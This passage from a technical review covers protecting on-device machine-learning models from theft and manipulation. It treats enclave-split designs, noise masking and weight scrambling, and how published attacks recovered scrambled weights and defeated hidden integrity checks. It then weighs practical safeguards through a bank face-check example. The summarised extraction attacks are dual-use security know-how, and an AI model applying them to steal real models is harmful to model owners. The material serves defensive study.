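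Putting more of the model in the enclave makes it harder to copy, but loses most of the speed gained by using ordinary hardware. For the four designs with an adjustable split, the enclave had to do between 82% and 95% of the calculation, on average, before copying became as hard as with full shielding. The amount needed was also hard to predict, so a developer would have to attack their own model to find out how much to shield. When the researchers shielded the last layers of a network called AlexNet, 39% of the calculation was enough for two of the image collections, while the other two required 100%.

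### Splitting before training

Zhang and colleagues designed an alternative, TEESlice, in which the developer splits the model before training it. The developer starts with a public model and leaves its weights unchanged, adds small pieces called slices that connect the public layers, and trains only the slices on the private data. The training program removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. On the device, the enclave runs the slices and the ReLU steps, and the GPU runs the public layers, which anyone can already download.

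Attackers' copies of a TEESlice model were 1.23 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded one, and membership inference was no better than guessing. When the researchers allowed the attacker up to 30,000 queries, they found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. On average, the enclave did about 5% of the calculation. On a desktop computer with an older Intel enclave, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 2 to 8 when the whole model ran in the enclave and 103 to 495 on an unprotected GPU. TEESlice reduced model accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

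TEESlice can protect only what a developer adds to a public model. A company that trains a model from scratch has no public layers to run on the GPU. If it used a conventional split instead, an attacker would have no public model from which to replace the layers hidden in the enclave, but would still get every layer outside it.

Developers often adapt language models in a similar way, by training small sets of extra weights called adapters. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that keeping all the adapters in the enclave causes too much delay, because data has to travel in and out of it so often. Its design shields the adapters that would help a thief most and moves the others to the GPU. This puts some privately trained weights back outside the enclave, so the design's security depends on choosing the right adapters to shield.

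### Hiding data from the GPU

Even in TEESlice, an attacker could solve for the slices' weights if the GPU received the exact numbers that pass between layers. The enclave therefore adds random noise to these numbers before sending them to the GPU, as the trusted party does in *SLIP-SEC*.

Let a be the data entering a layer, W the layer's weights and m the secret noise. The GPU receives a + m and returns (a + m)W. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the enclave can recover the right answer by subtracting the effect of the noise:

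(a + m)W − mW = aW

Suppose a = (2, 1), m = (5, −3), and one column of W is (4, 1). The GPU receives (7, −2) and returns 7 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 26. The enclave already has the noise's contribution, 5 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 17, and subtracts it to get 9. This matches the answer without noise, 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9.

Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, as in multi-party computation. The method works only for linear steps. The ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs, so the enclave usually has to remove the noise, apply the ReLU itself and add new noise for the next layer.

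The noise hides the data but not W, which the GPU needs for the multiplication. W must therefore be either public, as in TEESlice, or scrambled.

Fresh noise also slows inference. Calculating mW takes as much work as calculating aW, so an enclave that does this for every request saves no work by offloading the layer. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), Saini, Jiang and Liu measured the delay for Llama-3-8B on a server with an Intel enclave. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds when the enclave calculated the effect of fresh noise each time, and 3.61 seconds when it used values prepared in advance.

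The enclave could prepare separate noise for every future token while the device is idle. But for this model, the noise and its effect would take up about 74 kilobytes per layer for each token, or 2.4 megabytes for all 32 layers. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would need 2.4 gigabytes.

### Why reusing noise fails

A cheaper approach is to prepare a small number, K, of noise vectors and mix them in random proportions each time:

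m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α<sub>K</sub>n<sub>K</sub>

The enclave stores the effect of each vector (n₁W, n₂W and so on) and mixes the effects in the same proportions as the vectors. With K = 10, this takes 0.7 megabytes per layer and 0.23 milliseconds, compared with about 70 milliseconds for fresh noise.

The noise changes every time, but it always lies in the same K-dimensional space. Suppose K = 1 and the only stored vector is (5, −3), so every mask is a multiple of it. An observer who works this out can calculate 3x + 5y from any masked pair (x, y), which cancels the noise because 3 × 5 + 5 × (−3) = 0.

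| Noise added to (2, 1) | What the GPU receives | 3x + 5y |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −3) | (7, −2) | 11 |
| (10, −6) | (12, −5) | 11 |
| (−15, 9) | (−13, 10) | 11 |

The unmasked data gives the same value, 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, so the observer has learned something about the data that the noise should have hidden. In Llama-3-8B, the enclave masks a vector of 14,336 numbers. Ten noise vectors hide ten of its dimensions and leave the other 14,326 exposed.

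Saini and colleagues used this to attack a design based on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a model's weights and keeps the correct order in the enclave. The attacker controls the GPU, so they can send the enclave any data. If they send only zeros, the enclave returns pure noise, and slightly more than K such queries reveal the space the noise lies in. The attacker then sends a vector with a single 1, filters out the noise and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole shuffle.

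Recovering one layer's shuffle in Llama-3-8B took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took about 101 minutes. The unscrambled Llama model matched the original's score on a mathematics test. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

The researchers attacked their own simulation of the protection, not a product. They also added the reused noise to TransLinkGuard, arguing that it would otherwise be too slow for large models. The result is strong evidence against reusing noise, but an implementation with fresh noise would not have this flaw. *SLIP-SEC* uses the same masking and subtracting steps, but the researchers did not attack it.

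Two obvious fixes failed. Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time only forced the attacker to collect more samples. Storing more vectors slowed the attack proportionally, but an enclave with 128 megabytes of memory could hold at most about 56 vectors per layer for this model.

### Defeating hidden checks

A device holder may also want to change the GPU's results. SOTER and another design, TSQP, try to detect this by mixing test inputs into the data they send to the GPU. The enclave already has the correct results for these inputs, so a wrong result reveals the tampering.

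To save time, SOTER makes all its test questions by mixing ten stored ones, which creates the same weakness as reused noise. Saini and colleagues collected two batches of traffic to the GPU. The genuine data differed between batches, but the test questions in both came from the same ten-dimensional space. The researchers found the space the batches shared, which let them identify every test question, answer it correctly and tamper with everything else.

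This attack needs no special queries, because the attacker only has to watch normal traffic. However, the researchers used random numbers instead of a real model's data. Data from real requests may share patterns, which could make the test questions harder to pick out.

### Scrambled weights

Many designs give the GPU all the large layers in scrambled form and let the enclave correct the results. The scrambling has to be simple, or correcting the results would take as long as running the layer. Most designs shuffle the columns of weights, multiply each column by a secret number, change a few weights, or add a simple pattern to all of them.

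Shuffling alone may not hinder a thief. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026), which examines a related method for hiding data, explains that a network works just as well after shuffling if each layer's outputs stay in the order the next layer expects. In that case, the thief can run the shuffled copy without finding the original order.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, examined scrambling methods for language models. The shared weakness that *Game of Arrows* identifies is that scrambled columns still point in almost the same direction as the originals. Suppose a column in the public model is (4, 1), and private training changes it to (4.2, 1.1). The enclave multiplies it by a secret 3, which gives (12.6, 3.3), and hides it among hundreds of other columns. The attacker can compare directions using

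cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

which equals 1 if u and v point the same way. The scrambled column scores more than 0.999 with (4, 1), but only 0.21 with another public column such as (1, −2). The attacker therefore knows where it belongs. It is also 3.16 times as long as the public column, which is a good estimate of the secret multiplier.

The same researchers proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column and then shuffles the columns. The addition changes the columns' directions, so they no longer match the public ones.

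Attacks soon broke the defence. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes one from August 2026 that needs only the scrambled weights and the public model, and no queries. The following month, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak and four other designs with a single method, Collapse.

Zhou and colleagues first showed that the scrambling in seven published designs fits one formula:

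scrambled weights = (W + S + L) × D × Π

Here S changes a few weights, L adds multiples of a few secret vectors, D multiplies each column by a number, and Π shuffles the columns. Most designs use only one of these operations, while ArrowCloak uses L, D and Π.

None of the operations hides enough. D and Π leave each column's direction unchanged, and S leaves most weights unchanged. L changes every column, but only in a few directions. For instance, if its secret vector were (0, 0, 1), L would change only the third number in each column and leave the first two exposed. A vector that doesn't line up with a single coordinate hides just as little, but the attacker has to find that vector first.

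Some designs change their secret values every few requests so that an attacker cannot gather information about any one set. Collapse exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. With four versions, the attacker can line up the columns, work out which directions the secret vectors occupy and remove them. The attacker then uses the public model to help restore the original order and scale, and a little training on the victim's answers corrects most of the remaining errors.

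The researchers tested four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights. An attacker who ignored the scrambled weights and trained the public model on the victim's answers reached an average accuracy of 62.5%. An attacker using Collapse reached 90.3% to 90.6% on all five designs, close to the maximum of 91.1% reached by an attacker who had the unscrambled weights.

One of the five was LoRO, which uses only L. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) had reported a relative copying accuracy of just 0.94 in its own tests, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier methods. LoRO evidently resisted the attacks its designers tried but failed against one designed around its structure.

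Zhou and colleagues attacked the scrambling formulas without building each system in full. They ran each test once, and the attacker always knew the public model. They could not have aligned the columns with a public model if the victim had trained its own model from scratch.

They also proposed a stronger scrambling method that mixes both columns and rows. Against Collapse, it reduced the attacker's average accuracy to the level of someone without the scrambled weights. They state that they did not adapt the attack to the new defence, so this is weak evidence that it is secure. The method is also slow. In their prototype, one block of the language model BERT took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took about 5. The rest was spent scrambling, moving data and correcting the results. ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds.

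### Amulet and MirageNet

*Amulet* avoids most of this back-and-forth by scrambling the whole model so that each layer can pass its scrambled output directly to the next. The enclave handles only the input and the final result. In a simplified example with single numbers, suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 4. The enclave multiplies the input by a secret number, 5, and sends the GPU 10. The GPU stores the weight as 4 × 3/5 = 2.4, which removes the 5 and introduces a new secret, 3. The GPU computes 10 × 2.4 = 24, and the enclave divides by 3 to get the right answer, 8. In a longer network, the next stored weight would remove the 3 and introduce another secret.

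Amulet scrambles each weight matrix W with large random matrices, turning it into Q⁻¹WS, where Q and S are secret. This scrambling would mix positive and negative numbers in ReLU steps, so the GPU temporarily converts it into a shuffle combined with positive multipliers. ReLU handles these correctly, since ReLU(3x) = 3 × ReLU(x).

On a laptop, models protected this way took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones, and ran 8 to 9 times faster than they would have in the enclave. These times exclude preparing fresh secrets for each request, which took about 0.7 seconds for BERT and the smallest GPT-2 model. A device can do this while idle, but someone who sends many requests in a row may have to wait. The scrambled files can also be much larger, and one image model grew from 223 to 677 megabytes.

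The Amulet paper offers a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. It considers each layer separately and argues that combining layers leaks nothing more, but the paper's own formulas for language models contradict this. Two of the matrices in each attention block (the part that relates words to each other) become N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON, where V and O are the original weights. Anyone can multiply the scrambled versions together:

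(N⁻¹VS)(S⁻¹ON) = N⁻¹(VO)N

The secret S disappears, and the remaining scrambling does not change the sum of the diagonal entries of VO, so the attacker learns that sum exactly. That single number would not be enough to steal a model, but the claim of zero leakage is false for this part of the design. It is unclear whether an attacker could recover more by combining many such leaks with a public model.

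*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image models by splitting each filter, a small grid of weights, into a leftover part and a mixture of shared parts. It adds decoys and shuffles everything, and the enclave keeps the instructions for recombining the results. For example, the GPU might hold −2 and 3 in place of the weight 4, while the enclave stores the formula 4 = −2 + 2 × 3.

To save time, the published algorithm uses the same mixture for every filter in a layer. In the example, a second weight of 1.5 would be stored as −4.5. The stored values, −2 and −4.5, differ by 2.5, and so do the real weights. An attacker can therefore cancel out the mixture by subtracting one stored filter from another, although the shuffling still hides which filter is which. The shared mixture resembles the single secret vector in ArrowCloak, so an attack like Collapse would be an obvious test of the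 algorithm.

Zheng and colleagues report that attacks on their design did no better than guessing. They also state in their abstract that the design reduces overhead by 16% compared with similarly secure methods, but this figure is unreliable because it is followed by a note to replace it with the real value.

### Outside testing and the enclave itself

Outside researchers have broken the simple splits, as well as SOTER, ShadowNet, TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak. There seem to be no published outside attacks on TEESlice, Amulet or MirageNet. TEESlice has the best argument for its security, because it gives the GPU no privately trained weights. Amulet and MirageNet give the GPU scrambled private weights, as the broken designs did. *SLIM*, a newer paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, introduces another scrambling method and describes the existing ones as either secure but slow, or fast but insecure.

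All of these tests assume that the enclave works perfectly. The researchers excluded side channels, and none of them combined their attacks with a physical attack on the enclave. An attacker who could read the enclave's memory would find the shuffles, multipliers and noise vectors, and could use them to unscramble everything on the GPU. With TEESlice, the attacker would find the private slices.

A split model is therefore no safer than a whole model in the same enclave, and any flaw in the splitting gives attackers another way to attack it. The advantage of splitting is speed, which matters most on devices whose enclaves have little memory and cannot use the GPU or NPU.

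## Practical safeguards and the evidence for each

Before using enclaves or split models to protect a model's weights, a deployer has other choices to make, starting with whether the model should leave the server at all. Suppose a bank wants its app to check, on the customer's phone, whether the camera is pointed at a live face or a photograph of one. A fraudster with a stolen photograph of a customer can install the app on their own phone, so the attacker holds the device that runs the check.

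In guidance that took effect on July 15, 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests taking one real device and asking what it decides by itself, what inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or someone compromises it, and what fallback exists.

The bank's app checks whether a face is live. The result depends on the camera, the code that prepares the picture, the model file and the cut-off score. A wrong result could let a fraudster into somebody's account. As a fallback, the bank could run a second check on its server or have its staff call the customer. A competitor who copied the model would cost the bank some money, but a fraudster who could pass the check at will would probably cost it far more. Many of the safeguards below work better against copying than against fraud.

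### Keeping the model or the decision on a server

The bank could run the model that checks the face on its own server, and use a small model on the phone only to detect when the customer needs to move closer or find better light. The fraudster can then copy only the small model. The bank can also count attempts and replace the main model without waiting for customers to update the app. But customers have to upload pictures of their faces, and the check doesn't work without a connection.

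If the whole check has to run on the phone, the bank can still make the final decision. If the app only reports "live" to the server and the server then opens the account, a fraudster can patch the app to report "live" every time, without attacking the model. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating a model's output as advice. A separate program with fixed rules, called a mediator, controls which actions are allowed and how often, and releases credentials only for those. Actions with serious consequences need independent approval or some other safeguard. The bank might show the customer a balance after a "live" result, but require confirmation from a phone the customer has already registered before sending a large sum to a new account.

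Microsoft reports no tests of this design, but it should help because a fraudster who controls the phone still does not control the server's rules. The fraudster does control what the phone sends, though, so a forged video may fool the server's model too. Microsoft also warns that a mediator cannot guarantee that every action it permits is safe.

### Shipping less

Putting a smaller model on the device leaves less for a thief to steal. If the bank's server model also detects masks and face-swapping software, the phone version can leave those abilities out. Smaller models are usually less accurate, though. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give the example of the smallest version of Whisper, a speech recognition model, which takes up about 40 megabytes but makes many more mistakes. There seems to be no study of how much a smaller model reduces what a thief gains, and a small model is not necessarily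 harder to fool.

Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays inactive in the full-precision model and activates when the developer shrinks the model by rounding its weights to 8-bit integers. Developers therefore have to test the exact file they ship as well as the version they trained.

### Protecting the training data

The bank's model cannot leak photographs it was never trained on. The bank could train it on photographs of paid volunteers instead of customers, although the model may then work less well on people who do not resemble the volunteers.

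If the bank needs customers' data, it can use differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the finished model. A training method has this property, with privacy level ε, if for every record and every possible set of results

P(result with the record) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The developer usually achieves this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. The common version also allows a tiny probability that the limit fails.

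The limit applies to anything that anyone can calculate from the weights, so it still holds after a thief has copied them. It also puts a ceiling on membership inference. The share of training records that an attacker correctly identifies can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the share of outside records that the attacker wrongly accuses. For an attacker who wrongly accuses 1 outsider in 10,000, the ceilings are:

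| ε | Most training records the attacker can identify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 20 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 in 10,000 |

By comparison, Golbari and colleagues used the weights of an ordinary classifier to identify 276 in 10,000 training images at the same error rate. A small ε would have ruled that out, but an ε of 8 would not. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the bank has 20 pictures of one customer and protects each separately with ε = 1, the guarantee for that customer is only ε = 20, which is practically worthless. The bank should therefore treat all of a customer's pictures as one record.

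The noise lowers accuracy, usually most for groups with few training examples. A face check could then reject more honest customers from those groups. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include differential privacy among the techniques that may be too demanding for small devices, but this version adds its noise during training, so the phone does no extra work. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying or fooling the model.

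### Hiding scores and varying models

The bank could design the app to show only "live" or "not live". This takes little effort and slows attackers down, but someone with the device may still be able to read the model's score from memory or call the model through the app's own code.

Hiding scores works better if the calculation happens on a server or in an enclave. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one enclave design, Penetralium, that slightly alters the model's probabilities before releasing them, to hinder attacks on the training data.

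Giving each phone a different version of the model would not help this bank. Zhang and colleagues found that such variation makes it harder to reuse an attack from one device on another, but the fraudster in this case runs the check on their own phone and can attack the version installed there. The bank would also have to test, sign and update every version.

### Verified boot and signed models

With verified boot, each stage of a device's startup checks the signature of the next, beginning with code that the manufacturer built into the hardware. This stops malware from permanently replacing the operating system. In the experiments on Apple's built-in models, restarting the phone undid the researchers' changes. Phone makers already provide verified boot, so the bank pays little for it, but the bank may lose honest customers if it refuses to serve modified phones. Verified boot also doesn't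 stop attackers from gaining administrator rights after startup through a flaw in the running system.

A supplier can protect a model file by signing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The app checks both the fingerprint and the signature before loading the model. Models often consist of several files, so a format from OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, uses one signature for a list of all their fingerprints, including those of weights, configuration files and datasets. The check fails if any file is replaced.

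Google (2025) recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads a model to a public site, puts it into an application, or uses it to train another model. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that producers also sign claims about their models, since customers often cannot inspect the training data or process. Customers first have to decide whether they trust the signer.

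If the bank buys its face model from a supplier, a signature can show whether someone changed the file in transit, but not whether the file already contained a backdoor when it was signed. Google assumes in its advice that nobody has compromised the training systems. Microsoft also asks for evidence that the system that built the model was in an approved state, though this would not expose a dishonest supplier.

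The check runs on the fraudster's phone, in software the fraudster can change. A 2021 tool called MMGuard makes this harder by tying the model to one app. It derives a key from the app's and the owner's signatures, and the model gives poor answers without that key. It also blocks altered models from running. According to Huang and colleagues, MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's startup time. A skilled attacker can still study the app's code and work around the check.

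Small sensors can use hardware to protect a model while it is running. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe IoTCloak, which sets watchpoints on the memory that holds the model. If a program tries to write there, the processor interrupts it and hands control to protected code. This addresses malware that tries to alter the model on an unattended device, but reading the weights does not trigger the interrupt.

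### Encrypting the file and controlling the key

Encrypting a model file stops a thief from simply unpacking it from the app. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 21 encrypted models in 403 Google Play apps and recovered 19 of them, while the method from *Mind Your Weight(s)* recovered only seven. The newer tool also records the data that passes through the functions that handle the model, and uses it to fill in missing parts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Nayan and colleagues failed to capture any of ten encrypted models more because of their tool than because of the encryption.

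The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends encrypting the model separately for each device where possible, so that a copied file does not work elsewhere. This makes mass copying harder but does not protect the decrypted model in a phone's memory.

A model owner can also withhold the key until the device proves what it is running. Microsoft advises using attestation to check the machine, and signed records of origin to check the model and other files. The owner needs both checks because either the machine or the model can be compromised while the other is sound. Microsoft treats permission to use the model as a renewable lease, which expires if fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

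The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open standard for releasing keys in this way. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange that follows the usual steps of attestation, but the key service first issues a random challenge that the protected program can use only once. The hardware's signed report includes this challenge, which shows that the report is new, and the program's encryption key. If the report passes and the service finds no revoked certificates, the service encrypts the model's key with the program's key so that only the program can decrypt it.

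OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration runs both sides in one ordinary Python program without this hardware, using synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic checks for the GPU. Anyone adopting the standard therefore has to test it on their own machines. The standard also cannot distinguish a genuine report from one that an attacker has signed with a stolen hardware key, as in TEE.fail.

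OPAQUE reports using server hardware, so the standard would suit the bank if it licensed its model to another company. It does not yet solve the problem on customers' phones. Researchers have built phone enclaves that run whole models, but Huang and colleagues point out that phones still lack a widely adopted system that lets ordinary developers use these enclaves without extra work.

### What AISeal protects

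Google announced AISeal, an enclave system for Android phones, in October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for personal data that AI assistants use, such as information from messages and calendars. It runs in a virtual machine isolated from Android. An assistant could search the data and summarise the user's schedule inside the vault, then release only the summary. Google designed AISeal to keep the data safe even if an attacker takes over the operating system.

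AISeal chiefly protects the user, while the Weight Custody Manifest protects the model owner from the customer. If the bank could run its face check in a vault like AISeal, it would be harder for malware on a customer's phone to steal the pictures, but the bank could not necessarily hide its model from a fraudster who owns the phone. Ang and Jiang leave running language models and other large models inside AISeal to "future integrations".

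pKVM, the software that isolates the vault, has stronger evidence behind it than most designs. Google announced that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security certification scheme. SecurityWeek reports that this level requires resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate covers pKVM but not everything Google has built on top of it.

### Obfuscation

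Developers can also make a model harder to understand, often without an enclave. Huang and colleagues compare several tools for this, including ModelObfuscator, DynaMO, CustomDLCoder and NNSplitter. NNSplitter needs protected hardware, but the others use only software.

| Tool | How it hides the model | Reported effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames parts, disguises the structure and adds extra layers | Similarity to the original structure falls to 0.67 | About 1% more delay, 20% more memory, and 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes added to the app |
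| DynaMO | Changes the weights and links operations so that they work correctly only together | Share of weights extracted falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| CustomDLCoder | Turns the model into C or C++ code | No separate model file to find | The developer must ship compiled code |
| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in protected hardware | Accuracy without those weights falls to 10% | Needs an enclave |

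The ModelObfuscator team later showed that an attacker could defeat it by watching the model run, and built DynaMO in response. Even with DynaMO, the attack recovered about half of the weights. NNSplitter may also be weaker than it looks, because a thief who has 99.998% of the weights might be able to repair the model with a little training, much as Zhang and colleagues replaced missing layers with public ones.

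The software tools are a fairly cheap way for the bank to delay someone who wants the weights, though the weights must still be assembled when the model runs. The tools don't protect against an app patched to always report "live".

### Checking inputs

An input check tests a picture for signs of manipulation before it reaches the model. The bank's server could prompt the customer to turn their head in a random direction, which would defeat an old recording. Software that animates a stolen photograph in real time might still pass.

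The server could also compress each picture again before checking it, since JPEG compression removed part of the alteration in the SafetyCore attack. But an attacker who expects the compression can design an alteration that survives it, and heavy compression may remove details that the bank needs to recognise a live face.

These checks should run on the server where possible, because whoever holds the phone can modify the code that prepares pictures on it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to test regularly with false sensor data and deceptive inputs, and to confirm that alerts and fallbacks work. These tests would give the bank more relevant evidence than high accuracy on ordinary photographs.

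### Monitoring queries

Attackers looking for a weakness often send unusual inputs. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to detect these on the device with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal data usually reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual input. The system looks at use over time, since one strange query may be an accident.

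The researchers wanted to protect business rules that a model's answers can reveal. In one example, a bank's app chooses credit card offers, and a customer tries many inputs to find the best offer. They tested simple attacks on models that recognise physical activities or handwritten digits. With 100 random queries, the attacker saw every possible answer from the activity neural network and 90.5% of the possible answers from the digit neural network.

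Hiding how the model worked slowed the attacker more than it reduced the information leaked. One attack on a neural network took about 0.09 seconds when the attacker knew which inputs the model used, and 18 seconds when the app also collected 1,000 irrelevant inputs. The attack was almost 200 times slower but still fast enough for a fraudster to use.

SODA detected hostile use with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries, with little added delay. Most alerts could still be false, because most of the bank's customers are honest. Suppose 100 of its one million customers are fraudsters, and the system catches 89% of them but wrongly flags 11% of honest customers. It would flag 89 fraudsters and about 110,000 honest people, so only about one alert in 1,200 would be correct. The bank could use an alert to ask for another form of identification, but should not lock accounts because of it.

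More seriously, Atrey and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read the memory of a running program. A fraudster with administrator rights can read it, and could also copy the model and test it where no monitor is running. SODA may therefore catch casual misuse through an unmodified app, but the paper is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker who holds the device.

The bank can do some monitoring from its server. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends collecting the number of model runs, the confidence of the answers, the fingerprints of the model and firmware, and attestation results. Devices that lose their connection should sign these logs and send them later. A sudden jump in the number of checks, or a phone that stops sending logs, could prompt the bank to investigate. Collecting this information removes some of the privacy customers gain from running the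 model locally.

### Tamper-resistant chips

Some devices need protection against people who open the case and probe the processor. In November 2026, AMD announced chips with a second layer bonded over the back of the main silicon layer. Sensors in this second layer detect physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone damages or removes the layer. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the company's press release, says that customers should receive samples in the second half of 2027 and that production should begin in the first half of 2028.

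AMD intends the chips for uses such as defence, industrial equipment and financial technology. A bank could perhaps use them in its own cash machines, but it cannot choose the chips in customers' phones. The announcement gives no price and no results from attacks by outsiders. Even if a chip resists probing, an attacker could still send ordinary queries to the model running on it or exploit any flaws in its software.

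### Updates, revocation and disposal

When the bank learns that a certain kind of picture fools its model, it can train and release a new version. The server must then refuse results from old versions, or the fraudster can keep using the old app. Some customers will have to update before they can use their accounts.

An update may not stop the attack, just as varying the models between devices did not stop every attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. The bank should therefore test a new version against old attacks before releasing it.

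Revoking a device's key stops the device from decrypting the model again, but doesn't recover weights that someone has already copied. Revocation also depends on the device contacting the key service. With a 24-hour lease, a stolen device could keep running the model for up to a day after the bank revoked its access. A one-hour lease would shorten that period, but an honest customer would lose the face check after an hour without a signal. Microsoft warns that disconnected devices cannot rely on live revocation, and advises postponing risky operations when the device cannot provide acceptable evidence.

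The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends revoking the credentials of lost and retired devices, wiping lost ones remotely, and destroying the encryption keys of retired ones so that nobody can read the stored model. The bank could do this with tablets in its branches, though a stolen tablet that is kept offline would not receive the command to wipe it. The bank has no comparable control over customers' own phones.

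### Watermarks

A watermark helps a model owner recognise a stolen model. *THEMIS* uses a harmless backdoor as the watermark. The tool extracts a model from an app, rebuilds it in an editable form, and adjusts selected weights so that pictures with a secret mark produce a chosen answer. It then puts the model back into the app. If the owner suspects another app of using the model, they can send that app marked pictures and count how often it gives the chosen answer, without seeing the weights of the model inside.

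The researchers designed the tool for app stores, which could use it to protect models for developers who lack the expertise. It marked models in 327 of 403 real apps (81%). It failed on the rest because they blocked repackaging or used encryption that the tool could not get past.

The effect on accuracy depends on the available data. In laboratory tests with no labels or original data, the marked models gave the chosen answer for 80% to 90% of marked pictures, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by as much as 12.76 percentage points. With plenty of suitable data, they gave the chosen answer for 93% to 99% of marked pictures, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The bank has its own training data, so its results should be closer to the second set.

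To decide when a model counts as stolen, the researchers compared 100 marked models with 100 unmarked ones and set a threshold of 40%. Suppose the bank sends 20 marked pictures to a competitor's app, and an unrelated model would give the chosen answer to each with a probability of 5%. The chance that it does so for at least eight of the 20 is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.05<sup>k</sup> × 0.95<sup>20 − k</sup>, for k from 8 to 20

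which is about three in a million. This assumes that the answers are independent, which similar pictures may not be. The bank should also make the chosen answer "not live". If a secret mark made the model answer "live", anyone who discovered the mark could use it to pass the check.

Watermarks do not prevent theft, and a thief may be able to remove them. THEMIS reports that its watermark survived three attacks in which a thief trained a copy on the model's answers. It did not test retraining or pruning the stolen model itself, because phone models normally do not allow either. But the THEMIS tool makes such models writable, and REOM converted most of the phone models in its tests into a form that supports training. A determined thief could therefore try retraining or pruning a stolen model to remove its watermark.

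In their review of phone AI, Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that converting the model to another format, or changing its inputs and outputs, can stop the mark from working. Yujin Huang led both the review and the work on the tool. The owner also needs some way to query the suspected copy, which may be impossible if a competitor uses it privately.

### Where the research effort has gone

Readers can use the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues to roughly compare the attacks researchers study with the defences they build. The review lists each paper under one main type of attack.

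| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the model with altered inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Stealing the model | 4 | 27 |
| Physical attacks and side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Exposing private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its software | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or slowing the device | 1 | 0 |

The attack papers add up to 17, but the defence papers add up to 43, one short of the stated 44. The share of defences that concern theft is half in the abstract, about two thirds in the conclusion, and 61% by count (27 out of 44). The total number of papers is 71 in the introduction but 61 in the table of selected papers. The other ten may be the earlier surveys that the review discusses separately.

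Despite these discrepancies, the main pattern is that researchers have mostly defended models against theft. The literature on phone models therefore offers the bank many ways to hide the weights, but little advice that has been tested on how to handle pictures that fool the check.

Defences may exist despite the two zeros in the table. The reviewers' search required terms such as "on-device inference" or "mobile AI", so it would miss general research on making classifiers more robust. Their search terms for defences also included enclaves, obfuscation and privacy, but not adversarial training. Some defences against theft may also make a model harder to fool, because they hide its gradients. The reviewers describe one of the 44, FakeNN, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, and Huang and colleagues list software obfuscation as another.
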